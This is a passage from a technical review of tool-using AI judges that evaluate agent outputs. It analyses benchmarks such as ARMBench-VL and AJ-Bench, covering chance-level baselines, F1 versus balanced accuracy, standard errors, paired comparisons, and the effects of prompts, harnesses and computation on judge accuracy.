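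The tool-using judge first lists the folders and confirms that timeline.txt exists. It opens the file and then three of the documents the timeline mentions, which do contain dates in 2024. Next it checks the order. The first two entries, from different files, are for January 1, the third is for January 5 and the last is for December 1. Near the end, it looks for dates the agent might have missed. It opens four more files, finds no 2024 dates in them and accepts the work with high confidence.

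Some checks are much harder than others. The judge can confirm that timeline.txt exists by looking in the folder, and that the dates are in order by reading the file once. To confirm that nothing is missing, it has to read every file in the folder and apply all the rules about months, years and periods, which means redoing most of the task. The judge's log has 22 steps, compared with four tool calls by the agent.

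A judge may check only a sample of the files to save effort. A sample can reveal an error, but finding none doesn't prove that the list is complete. Just before the last four files, the judge writes that it will scan all text files for missed dates. Its final explanation then states that the agent extracted all the 2024 dates from all the files. Whether that conclusion was justified depends on how many of the remaining files the judge had read by then.

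The paper gives the judge's verdict on this task but not the benchmark's label, so the example illustrates the procedure without showing whether the judge was right. For the two judge models tested on every part of the benchmark, tools raised overall scores by about 13 points.

### Evidence on the live web

Replay can't restore the web, so for search tasks the judge opens current pages in a browser, and those pages may have changed since the annotators saw them. Shi and colleagues mention unstable network connections as a limitation, but a page that loads correctly can also have new content.

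In the film example, the report claims that *The Beekeeper* opened in both countries on January 12, 2024. The judge opens three of the report's cited pages, two on Box Office Mojo and one on Wikipedia, and accepts the item. Facts like this one are stable and appear on several sites. The report also links to a Reddit post and a YouTube video, which their owners could delete at any time.

A missing page is likely to push verdicts toward rejection. The instructions for the WideSearch items tell the judge to rely mainly on the report's own references and to reject an item if any claim is unverifiable. If a report was right but its source has since disappeared, a judge that follows the instructions may reject the item, and AJ-Bench will count that as a mistake. An unchanged judge could therefore score lower next year.

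Many pages are long, so the model that acts as judge summarizes them first, and only the summaries enter the judge's context. A summary that omits a release date would cause the same problem as the shortened trajectories in Sheshanarayana and Goli's study, except that here the judge could open the page again.

Saved copies of the pages would prevent most of this drift, but they would also limit the judge to sites that someone had saved. Part of the skill being tested is finding a better source when the cited one is weak.

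Recordings and saved states contain no evidence of how an agent behaves in situations it has not yet faced. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers agents that talk and act in a shared simulated world. To gather such evidence, the judge joins that world as another participant, plans a situation that should reveal a particular behavior, and watches what the agent says and does over the following turns. It also has tools that can inspect the surroundings but not alter them. This kind of judge is harder to benchmark. Two judges may create different situations and see different behavior, so one stored label can't be used to score both.

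## Chance levels, metrics and sample sizes

Ding and colleagues report accuracy for ARMBench-VL, while Shi and colleagues report F1 for AJ-Bench. To interpret either result, a reader needs to know what a judge could score without looking at the evidence and how much the score might change with a different set of items.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

When a judge rates one candidate as a success or a failure, there are four possible outcomes:

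| | Judge says success | Judge says failure |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate succeeded | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Candidate failed | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

The usual metrics combine these counts in different ways:

- **Accuracy** = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all verdicts that are right.
- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of "success" verdicts that are right.
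- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real successes that the judge accepts.
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so rejecting bad work doesn't directly raise the score. Accuracy counts true negatives, but if 92% of candidates fail, a judge that rejects everything is 92% accurate. Collot, Fraser and colleagues note in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) that pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, because every pair has one winner and one loser.

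### What guessing scores on ARMBench-VL

A judge that guesses at random gets 50% on items with two responses, 25% on items with four, and 50% on true-or-false items. The perception track mixes the first two formats. If its 295 items labeled only as pairwise have two responses each, as seems likely, guessing gives

(458 × 0.5 + 92 × 0.25) / 550 = 45.8%

If all 295 had four responses, the figure would be 32.4%.

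Ding and colleagues publish neither chance levels nor standard errors. The ones in this table come from applying standard formulas to their item counts:

| Track | Items | Guessing | Standard error of guessing | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 550 | 45.8 | 2.1 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Instructions | 489 | 50.0 | 2.3 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Documents | 460 | 50.0 | 2.3 | 52.4 | 58.7 |

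The standard error is the typical distance between a judge's measured score and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar items. For random guessing on the document track, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 460), or 2.3 points. ARM-Thinker's 52.4% is therefore only about one standard error above chance. It got 241 items right, while random guessing would average 230 and get at least 241 about one time in six. GPT-4o's 58.7% is almost four standard errors above chance, which is very unlikely to be luck.

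The lowest scores are also unlikely to be due to luck. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 41.1% on documents, almost four standard errors below chance. One possible cause is an imbalance between right and wrong responses among the 173 single-response items. If the model guessed on the pairs, it was right on only about a quarter of the single-response items. That would happen if three-quarters of those responses were wrong and the model accepted all of them.

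These calculations assume one verdict per item, with equal credit for each. Some benchmarks show each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge is right both times. Under that rule, a guesser would get 25% on pairs and about 34% on the document track, and ARM-Thinker's 52.4% would look much better. Ding and colleagues swapped the order of responses in some of their training data, but neither the paper nor its supplement describes such a rule for the test, though their evaluation code could contain one.

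They don't report label balance either, and the score of a judge that always gives the same answer depends on it. If 70% of the outputs in the instruction track broke their constraint, a judge that always answered "false" would score 70%, slightly more than GPT-4o. A coin flip is right half the time on true-or-false items whatever the balance.

### How large is the lead over GPT-4o?

ARM-Thinker's 1.3-point lead is well within sampling error. If the two averages are independent, the lead has a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +5.

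That calculation is probably too pessimistic because both judges saw the same items. An item that is hard for one judge is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference between their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the standard error of the difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. Here that would be about 1.2 points, so the lead would still be only about one standard error.

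The average also hides larger differences on two tasks. ARM-Thinker leads by 5.8 points on perception but trails by 6.3 on documents, and each gap is about two standard errors even without pairing. Saying that each judge may be better at a different task would be more informative than calling either the overall winner.

All of these standard errors treat items as independent, which they may not be. The 460 document items come from at most 135 documents, so each document has at least 3.4 items on average. If the search tool works badly on one document, several errors may result. With a correlation of 0.1 between items from the same document, the standard error on that track would rise from 2.3 to about 2.6 points.

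Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered items. The uncertainty can also be estimated by resampling whole documents instead of single items. Details like these can matter a great deal. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

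### A judge that always says "success"

Shi and colleagues don't state how many of AJ-Bench's 42 PowerPoint trajectories succeeded, but their error rates fit an even split. GPT-5-mini's false positive rate without tools is 14.29%, or 9 out of 63, and three runs on 21 failed trajectories would produce 63 verdicts. They also write on their project page that they balanced successes and failures in the office tasks.

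With an even split, the published rates give these counts over three runs:

| Judge | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini without tools | 21 | 42 | 9 | 54 | 45.05 | 59.5% |
| GPT-5-mini with tools | 45 | 18 | 10 | 53 | 76.28 | 77.8% |
| always "success" | 63 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 66.7 | 50.0% |
| always "failure" | 0 | 63 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 50.0% |

A judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 66.7, while GPT-5-mini without tools gets only 45.05 despite being more accurate. GPT-5-mini rejects most of the bad work, which raises F1 only slightly, but it also rejects two-thirds of the good work, which lowers F1 a lot.

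This also explains why the gain from tools looks so large in F1, which rises by 31 points while accuracy rises by 18. With tools, GPT-5-mini recognized 45 of the 63 successes, up from 21 without them, and its false positives stayed about the same.

The F1 gain depends on which outcome counts as positive. If failures counted as positive, the same verdicts would give an F1 of about 68 without tools and 79 with them, a gain of only 11 points.

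For the rest of AJ-Bench, a judge that labels every candidate a success scores 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of candidates that succeeded. Shi and colleagues' error rates imply the following shares. For web search, the shares refer to the individual items in each report.

| Part | Share successful | Always-success F1 | Static judges below it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 47% | 64.1 | 6 |
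| Deep web search | 66% | 79.6 | 5 |
| Files | 45% | 62.0 | 7 |
| Databases | 47% | 63.9 | 3 |
| Presentations | 50% | 66.7 | 10 |
| Text documents | 50% | 66.7 | 11 |
| Spreadsheets | 50% | 66.7 | 6 |

AJ-Bench's overall score is the unweighted average of its seven parts, so a judge that always answers "success" would score about 67.1. Nine of the 13 static judges score less than that, including Claude Opus 4.5 (66.8) and GPT-5 (61.0). The two models that Shi and colleagues tested with tools on every part score 72.4 and 77.3. Deep web search scores need particular caution because eight static judges score between 80 and 82 there, barely above what a judge would get by accepting every item.

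A judge can score below the baseline and still do better than chance, because the baseline of always saying "success" is the best strategy for guessing, and most judges don't follow it. If a share p of candidates are successful, a judge that says "success" at random for a share q of them would get an F1 of 2pq / (p + q). GPT-5-mini without tools accepted 24% of the PowerPoint trajectories, and random acceptance at that rate would score about 32. It scored 45, which is still lower than always saying "success" would score.

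### Balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for judges of this kind. It is the average of the share of successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects. A judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the mix of successes and failures, and swapping the positive and negative labels doesn't change the score. On the PowerPoint tasks, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy because there are as many successes as failures.

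Their argument starts from a common use of judges, which is comparing the success rates of two agents. If an agent truly succeeds on a share x of its tasks, the judge will report a share

y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

where TPR is the share of successes it accepts and FPR is the share of failures it accepts. A true difference between two agents therefore shrinks by a factor of TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J. For GPT-5-mini on PowerPoint, J is 0.19 without tools and 0.56 with them. Suppose one agent succeeds 40% of the time and another 60%. Without tools, the judge would report about 22% and 26%, a gap of only 4 points. With tools, it would report about 38% and 49%. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on both agents' work, which may not hold if one of them writes more persuasive reports.

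Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 cases in which a developer chooses among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that best ranked a set of models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The size of that advantage may not carry over to real judges, because the simulation drew both error rates at random from 0 to 1, which makes half of the judges worse than guessing. The case for balanced accuracy rests more on its formula, and applies only when the judge is used to rank models. If accepting bad work does more harm than rejecting good work, a developer needs to see the two error rates separately.

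### What three runs can show

Shi and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for each part of AJ-Bench. They ran each judge three times on the same trajectories and calculated

mean ± 4.30 × s / √3

where s is the standard deviation of the three scores. The multiplier is as large as 4.30 because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For GPT-5-mini on PowerPoint, the interval runs from 32.6 to 57.5 without tools and from 73.5 to 79.0 with them.

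These intervals show how much the score might vary if someone ran the same judge again on the same trajectories. Wang calls this prediction noise. They don't cover data noise, which comes from having chosen these tasks rather than others like them. The two add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Running the judge more often reduces the uncertainty from variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Wang gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, where one model always gets the same 50 right and another always gets the same 52 right. Confidence intervals based only on reruns would have zero width, but with other questions the order could easily reverse.

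AJ-Bench has a case nearly as extreme. On broad web search without tools, GPT-5-mini's interval runs from 60.68 to 61.00, although that part has only nine tasks. The interval is narrow because the three runs happened to agree closely, but nine tasks are too few to estimate the judge's score on broad web search in general to within a third of a point.

On PowerPoint, the interval with tools extends less than 3 points either side of the mean accuracy of 77.8%. A rough calculation for a single run on 42 independent trajectories gives a standard error of 6.4 points, which corresponds to an interval of about 13 points either side. Averaging three runs narrows this interval somewhat, but it may widen because the 42 trajectories come from only 21 tasks.

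Shi and colleagues describe the gain on deep web search as statistically reliable because the intervals with and without tools don't overlap. The gain is reliable for those 52 tasks, but the intervals leave out variation that could make it larger or smaller on another 52.

### Comparing verdicts item by item

A paired test is a better way to tell whether tools helped. For each trajectory i, the researcher calculates dᵢ, which is 1 if only the judge with tools was right, −1 if only the judge without tools was right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the gain in accuracy, and its standard error is

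√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

where n is the number of trajectories and d̄ is the average difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to more than two models.

On PowerPoint, the gain of 18 points is worth about eight trajectories per run. If the two sets of verdicts came from unrelated trajectories, its standard error would be about 10 points and the gain would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. Pairing could settle the matter in either direction:

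| Verdicts corrected with tools | Verdicts spoiled with tools | Net gain | Chance of a split at least this uneven if tools made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 4% |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 15% |

The accuracy is the same in both rows, but the first is much better evidence that tools help. The published error rates don't show which row is closer to the truth, and finding out would require the verdict on each trajectory.

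Pairing can also make small benchmarks more useful. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, an ordinary comparison of two models can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise usually makes up most of the noise left after pairing. Whether this also holds for judges with tools is an open question, since searching the live web adds other sources of variation between runs.

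### Figures to publish with a score

For GPT-5-mini with tools on PowerPoint, a useful result would fit in a few lines:

- **Items:** 42 trajectories from 21 tasks, half of them successful.
- **Chance level:** 50% accuracy for any constant answer, and an F1 of 66.7 for always saying "success".
- **Accuracy:** 77.8%.
- **Error rates:** 15.9% of failures accepted and 28.6% of successes rejected.
- **Uncertainty over tasks:** a standard error from resampling whole tasks, reported separately from the variation between runs.

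A benchmark with several tracks needs these figures for each track, and for each item format if a track mixes formats. For comparisons between judges, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. Releasing the individual verdicts would let other researchers calculate all of these.

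## What comparisons with static judges show about tools

A paired test can show that a judge does better with tools than without them, but it can't show that the tools are the reason. The better judge may also have had different training, a longer prompt, more computation or more information about the candidate. The papers on ARM-Thinker and AJ-Bench test the same model with tools on and off, which removes some of these differences but not all.

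### Training and tools in ARM-Thinker

ARM-Thinker's 18.5-point lead over its base model on ARMBench-VL combines the effects of extra training and tools, so Ding and colleagues also ran the two missing combinations:

| | Tools off | Tools on | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.1 | 44.3 | −1.8 |
| ARM-Thinker | 59.2 | 64.6 | +5.4 |
| Effect of training | +13.1 | +20.3 | |

The 18.5-point gain includes 13.1 points that appear with the tools switched off and another 5.4 that come from switching them on. About 70% of the gain therefore doesn't depend on having tools while judging.

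That split counts the training first and the tools second. In the opposite order, tools cost the base model 1.8 points and training then adds 20.3. Both versions add up to 18.5, and neither is the single correct division, because the effect of tools depends on the training. The interaction measures how much:

(64.6 − 59.2) − (44.3 − 46.1) = 7.2

If the effects of training and tools simply added up, ARM-Thinker with tools would score 46.1 + 13.1 − 1.8 = 57.4. It scores 7.2 points more, so the effect of tools is 7.2 points higher for the trained model than for the base model. Treating the four scores as independent gives this difference a standard error of about 2.5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain it, though luck could easily explain the base model's 1.8-point loss with tools.

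The training may have taught the model to find better evidence, or it may have stopped the tools from getting in its way. Either would produce an interaction. Ding and colleagues ran the same four combinations on three tests in which the models answer questions about detailed images instead of judging answers:

| Test | Effect of training, tools off | Effect of tools on ARM-Thinker | Effect of tools on the base model |
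|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL | +13.1 | +5.4 | −1.8 |
| V\*Bench | +6.8 | +4.2 | −25.1 |
| HR-Bench, 4K images | +7.5 | +3.5 | −9.0 |
| HR-Bench, 8K images | +5.9 | +3.2 | −12.8 |

The interaction on V\*Bench is 29.3 points, but most of it comes from the base model, which falls from 75.4% to 50.3% when given tools. Ding and colleagues write that this model rarely calls tools without training. If so, badly chosen crops can't explain most of the fall.

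The prompt might affect the scores. When Ding and colleagues evaluate agent-style models, they add instructions about where to write the reasoning, how to call a tool and how to mark the final answer. A model that hasn't been trained on this format could lose points even if all its crops are good. If the base model received those instructions only when its tools were on, the experiment changed both the prompt and the tools.

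Ding and colleagues also describe ARM-Thinker without tools as "comparable" to its base model, but in their results it scores 13.1 points higher on ARMBench-VL and six to eight points higher on the image tests. Their description understates the effect of training and makes the tools look more important than they are.

The four scores show that ARM-Thinker judges these items better with its tools than without them, but not that a judge needs tools to reach 64.6%. ARM-Thinker was trained with tools available and rewarded for calling them, so judging without them is unfamiliar to it. A model trained on the same data without tools might score above 59.2%. Xu and colleagues trained such a text-only counterpart for their Python judge, but Ding and colleagues report none for ARM-Thinker.

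### Which tasks gained most

In their introduction, Ding and colleagues write that the largest gains are on long documents and fine-grained perception, where a judge should benefit most from looking things up. They cite a chart that covers several benchmarks. The tracks of ARMBench-VL show a different order:

| Track | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | ARM-Thinker, with tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 41.1 | 52.4 | 11.3 |
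| Perception | 51.8 | 67.6 | 15.8 |
| Instructions | 45.4 | 73.8 | 28.4 |

The instruction track gained two and a half times as much as the document track, even though the reinforcement learning included no instruction-following cases. A validator can check a word count in one call, whereas after a page search the judge must still read a dense page.

These gains again combine training and tools, and the paper doesn't separate the two for each track. The average gain from tools puts a rough limit on how much they could have added to any one track. Tools added an average of 5.4 points over three tracks, or 16.2 points in total. If they hurt no track and all 16.2 points fell on instructions, training would still account for the other 12.2 points of that track's gain.

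No such limit exists for the document track, where page search could account for all, some or none of the 11.3 points. Ding and colleagues could settle this by publishing each track's score with tools off. They must already have these scores, because the 59.2% average is calculated from them.

### The same judge with and without tools on AJ-Bench

Shi and colleagues didn't train their judges, so training can't explain the difference between their runs. They tested two models on all of AJ-Bench with and without tools. The table gives F1, and includes the best judge without tools for comparison:

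| Part | GPT-5-mini, static | GPT-5-mini, tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, static | DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | Gemini 3 Pro, static |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 | 72.7 |
| Deep web search | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 | 81.3 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 | 75.7 |
| Databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 | 73.2 |
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
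| Text documents | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Spreadsheets | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 75.1 |

Tools raised GPT-5-mini's overall score by 13.4 points and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 12.9, and both models improved on every part.

F1 can exaggerate a gain when a judge just accepts more work. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem and can be calculated from the published error rates. Averaged over the seven parts, balanced accuracy rises with tools from about 61% to 73% for GPT-5-mini and from about 65% to 75% for DeepSeek. Both models still improve on every part. But DeepSeek's gain on deep web search shrinks from 19 points of F1 to about eight points of balanced accuracy, because with tools it accepts more of both good and bad work.

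The gains are also uneven across parts of the benchmark. The three office parts contain a fifth of the trajectories but account for 77% of GPT-5-mini's overall gain, because each part counts equally. Weighting parts by their number of trajectories would put the gain at about 9.5 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.7 for DeepSeek. GPT-5-mini gained less than two points of F1 on database work, and that figure is more useful than the overall gain to a developer who wants to check such work.

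Shi and colleagues tried four more models on three parts:

| Judge | Broad web search | Files | Presentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1 → 72.9 | 76.5 → 78.6 | 78.3 → 90.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 → 69.9 | 69.8 → 62.7 | 75.6 → 78.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.4 → 72.1 | 58.2 → 62.0 | 69.8 → 80.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.2 → 72.0 | 59.7 → 63.2 | 40.0 → 80.0 |

Judges scored higher with tools in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files dropped seven points with tools, to barely above the score for accepting every trajectory. The paper does not explain the drop or give error rates for this run, so it is unclear whether the judge accepted more bad work or rejected more good work.

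### Can tools make up for a weaker model?

Shi and colleagues conclude that their judges with tools consistently outperform the best static judges. But in the table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 75.1 without tools, almost three points more than GPT-5-mini with them.

DeepSeek with tools beats Gemini 3 Pro by 2.3 points, but only because of the office tasks, where DeepSeek averages 80.5 and Gemini 74.2. On the two search parts, files and databases, DeepSeek averages 75.0 and Gemini 75.7. Tools helped DeepSeek catch up with a stronger static judge on most tasks and overtake it where the judge needed to know what was on a screen.

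ARMBench-VL has a similar case. ARM-Thinker scores 59.2% without tools, four points below GPT-4o's 63.3%, and roughly matches GPT-4o when it can use them. A small judge with tools can evidently compete with a larger one that probably had none. The comparison may help a developer choose between them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges also differ in size and training.

Gemini 3 Pro's score doesn't show that strong judges can do without tools, because Shi and colleagues didn't test that model with them. The closest substitute is Gemini 3 Flash, whose static scores are within four points of Gemini 3 Pro's on all three parts where both have results. With tools, Gemini 3 Flash gained 12 points on presentations but only two on files.

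### Different instructions and different evidence

Each AJ-Bench comparison uses the same model for the static and tool-using versions, but the prompts differ in more than the list of tools. The prompts differ most in the office tasks.

The static judge gets a short prompt to look for errors, inconsistencies or failures. The tool-using judge gets several pages of advice, including instructions to focus on the result rather than the method, trust clear signs on the screen, and decide whether the agent met its main objective "even if the trajectory has some issues". Such advice could help a judge that is too strict, such as GPT-5-mini, which rejected two-thirds of the successful presentation work when it had no tools.

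Leniency can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that only became more lenient would accept more failures as well as more successes. On spreadsheets, GPT-5-mini went from accepting 37% of the failures to accepting 9%, and it also rejected fewer successes. To distinguish successes from failures more accurately, it must have had better evidence or made better use of the evidence it had.

A judge can get better evidence without a live desktop. The sample office trajectory in the paper lists the agent's clicks and drags and the file names of screenshots. If static judges received only this kind of list, they had to work out from mouse coordinates where an image ended up. The tool-using judge could open a description of the screen at any recorded step and click around in the restored environment. In the slide example, the description stored with the last step already gave the image's final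 position, so a static judge with that description might have reached the same verdict.

The two judges' prompts differ less in the other areas, and some of the differences put the tool-using judge at a disadvantage. For files and databases, the tool-using judge receives what is labeled in the prompt as a summary of the agent's work, while the static judge receives the trajectory. For deep web search, the static judge's prompt includes an instruction to follow the report's web links, which that judge cannot open.

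AJ-Bench therefore shows that tools, instructions and extra material together improve the verdicts of several models. The web search results come closest to isolating the effect of the tools, because both versions of the judge get similar rules and differ mainly in whether they can open a page. For office work, a fairer test would give the static judge the same advice as the judge with tools, along with the recorded screens.

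### How much a better prompt can do

Findeis and colleagues measured the effect of the prompt directly. They compared their tool system with static judges that used either a simple or a detailed prompt. With GPT-4o as the static judge, agreement with the labels was as follows:

| Pairs | Simple prompt | Detailed prompt | System with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 63% | 78% | 80–81% |
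| RewardMATH | 75.4% | 87.9% | 92.6–92.8% |

On long factual answers, the system with tools is almost the same in both comparisons. Findeis and colleagues reused its checks and final decisions and changed only the static judge that takes over when no tool seems useful, which happened on about 2% of these pairs. The system gained 18 points in one comparison and two in the other, so nearly all of that difference comes from the static judge it was compared with.

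RewardMATH, with 483 maths problems, shows the same pattern. The judge with tools scores 17 points higher than the judge with the simple prompt, but less than five points higher than the one with the detailed prompt. A researcher who tested only the simple prompt could have credited the tools with an improvement that comes mostly from a few extra lines in the prompt.

The tool system makes its final decision with its own prompt, and nobody combined the detailed prompt with its search results. We therefore can't conclude that web search would add only two points to a judge with the detailed prompt. The closest test gave GPT-4o direct access to web search and a code interpreter, without the rest of the system.

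Direct access didn't notably help on any of the four datasets in that test, with either prompt. It also made the detailed prompt less reliable, because GPT-4o often stopped following the required format and the program couldn't read a verdict. Findeis and colleagues report these unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Other comparisons should do the same, since a judge with tools may otherwise score low because of formatting errors rather than wrong verdicts.

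The coding results are the best evidence that the gains come from more than prompting. On the hard competition problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo with a simple prompt agreed with the labels 31% of the time, and the corresponding system with tools agreed 71% of the time. With GPT-4o and the detailed prompt, agreement rose from 38% to 72%. Running the code therefore made a large difference, and the better model and prompt together added little. Part of the gain, however, comes from removing the static judges' preference for GPT-4's failed solutions.

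The static judge with the detailed prompt beat the tool system on the school-level maths problems. Two of the 116 labels for these problems turned out to be wrong, and the tool system lost credit on both for consistently choosing the correct answer. But two problems are too few to explain its poor result.

Tools also slightly lowered scores on pairs they were not meant for. The loss on chat and safety pairs from RewardBench was less than two points, largely because the system left 74% of the pairs to the static judge. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the cases where the system used a tool and chose the wrong response. It had picked an unsuitable tool in nine of them, for instance by checking facts when the better response was a refusal. The static judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30.

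Together, the experiments show that a whole system with selected checks can judge better than the same model unaided, by a margin that depends on the prompt and the task. They don't show that access to tools alone is enough to improve judgment.

### Having the evidence and finding it

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judges that gather evidence, argues that reliable judgment requires a judge that can go beyond the material it starts with. A comparison in which only the tool-using judge sees the deciding evidence can't test this claim, because the static judge might do just as well if given the same evidence.

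*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The paper presents SAURON, a judge that searches both the trajectory and the final state of the environment, and checks each claim against its source before using it. In one example, an agent updates a report on household spending. The report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. To see both numbers, the judge needs the report and the trajectory, which contains the account data.

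The researchers compared five judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,586 human-labeled criteria from 100 tasks done by a personal-assistant agent. They computed F1 with unmet criteria as the positive class, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything.

| Judge | Sees final state | Sees trajectory | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | yes | yes | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | yes | no | 0.92 | $388 |
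| Archipelago | yes | no | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | no | no | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, an earlier system | yes | yes | 0.52 | $235 |

Autorubric is a static judge that sees only the agent's response. Its low score fits the idea that the response leaves out important evidence. But the earlier agentic system can inspect both sources and scores even lower, at 0.52, so access doesn't guarantee good verdicts. Archipelago judges from recorded changes between snapshots, without using tools to explore the environment. It scores the same as Gandalf, which does explore, so a judge may not need to search for evidence if the right evidence has already been collected.

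In a second experiment, Sanayei and colleagues planted faults in agents' work and paired each faulty version with a clean one, for 637 pairs. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean versions. To test whether its advantage came from having the full trajectory, the researchers gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full trajectory too, and both still did worse.

That rules out the simplest explanation, that SAURON wins only because the others lack the trajectory. It doesn't show that SAURON would beat a static judge given exactly the right excerpt. A full trajectory can contain dozens of events, and a judge may miss the deciding line among them. A better control would give the static judge only the relevant passages, such as the two Amazon totals.

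More material can make verdicts worse. Shi and colleagues gave their office judges a text description of the screen, a screenshot or both. Both together worked best for spreadsheets, but the screenshot alone worked better than both for text documents. A static judge that receives everything at once may therefore do worse than one that receives a good selection.

### The software around the model

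How a judge uses its evidence also depends on its harness, the software that supplies the prompts, runs the tools and determines when the judge must stop. Shi and colleagues tested this by replacing their harness with one based on ReAct, the cycle that ARM-Thinker also follows, while keeping the models and tasks the same.

On broad web search, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 65.9 to 51.1, which is almost ten points below its score without tools. On presentations, DeepSeek's score rose from 83.1 to 95.2. ReAct outperformed the static judge in nine of the ten results Shi and colleagues report for it. GPT-5-mini on broad web search is the exception to their claim that both harnesses consistently outperform the static judge.

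*Veritas* (2026), which presents a system for building judges of agent tasks, reports a still wider range. The same model, run in several existing harnesses, had agreement scores from 0.16 to 0.73 on τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents. The harness matters even when judges have equal access to the environment. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that environment access without their checking procedure gave only about half of their system's gain.

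A judge model may do poorly with tools because of the harness, and a good result in one harness may not carry over to another. Two judge models can be compared fairly only if they use the same harness. Testing whether tools help in general requires several harnesses, because any one may suit a particular model badly.

### More computation

A tool-using judge usually generates and reads more text than a static one. Some of its advantage could come from the extra computation, which a static judge could also use by reasoning longer or judging the same case several times.

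In tests by Shi and colleagues, more reasoning didn't reliably help judges that already had tools. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4 overall at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its thinking mode and 77.1 with it.

Without tools, GPT-5-mini ran only at low effort, so the main comparison is between two low-effort judges. Other static scores suggest that more effort alone wouldn't close the gap. Without tools, GPT-5, a larger model run with its default settings, scored 61.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 53.5. Both are far below the 72.4 that GPT-5-mini reached with tools at low effort. These are different models, though, and a direct test would run GPT-5-mini at every effort level with and without tools.

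Another experiment limited how many turns DeepSeek could take. Its scores rose with the limit on every part that Shi and colleagues tested, and the first few extra turns helped most. Presentations and text documents benefited more than other tasks from long interactions. Each extra turn brings both more evidence and more computation, so either could explain the higher scores. A strict limit may also cut a judge off before it finishes a check.

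Giving both judges the same token budget would separate the effect of tools from the effect of extra computation. Suppose the tool-using judge needs 40,000 tokens for a case and the static judge needs 8,000. The static judge could assess the case five times, with the majority verdict as its answer. If the tool-using judge still does better, total computation isn't the reason.

Published costs suggest that computation alone is unlikely to explain why some judges score higher. SAURON costs less than Gandalf and a seventh as much as Archipelago, yet scores higher than both. On τ²-bench, the judges built by *Veritas* beat the best existing harness without using more tokens than OpenCode, one of the harnesses in the comparison. All these judges inspect evidence, so the comparisons provide little information about how well a static judge could perform with the same budget.

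### Tools that the task does not need

Merely offering a tool can change how a model behaves. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, then repeated the questions with a related but useless tool available. One question was which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather, and the tool looked up current weather.

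| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

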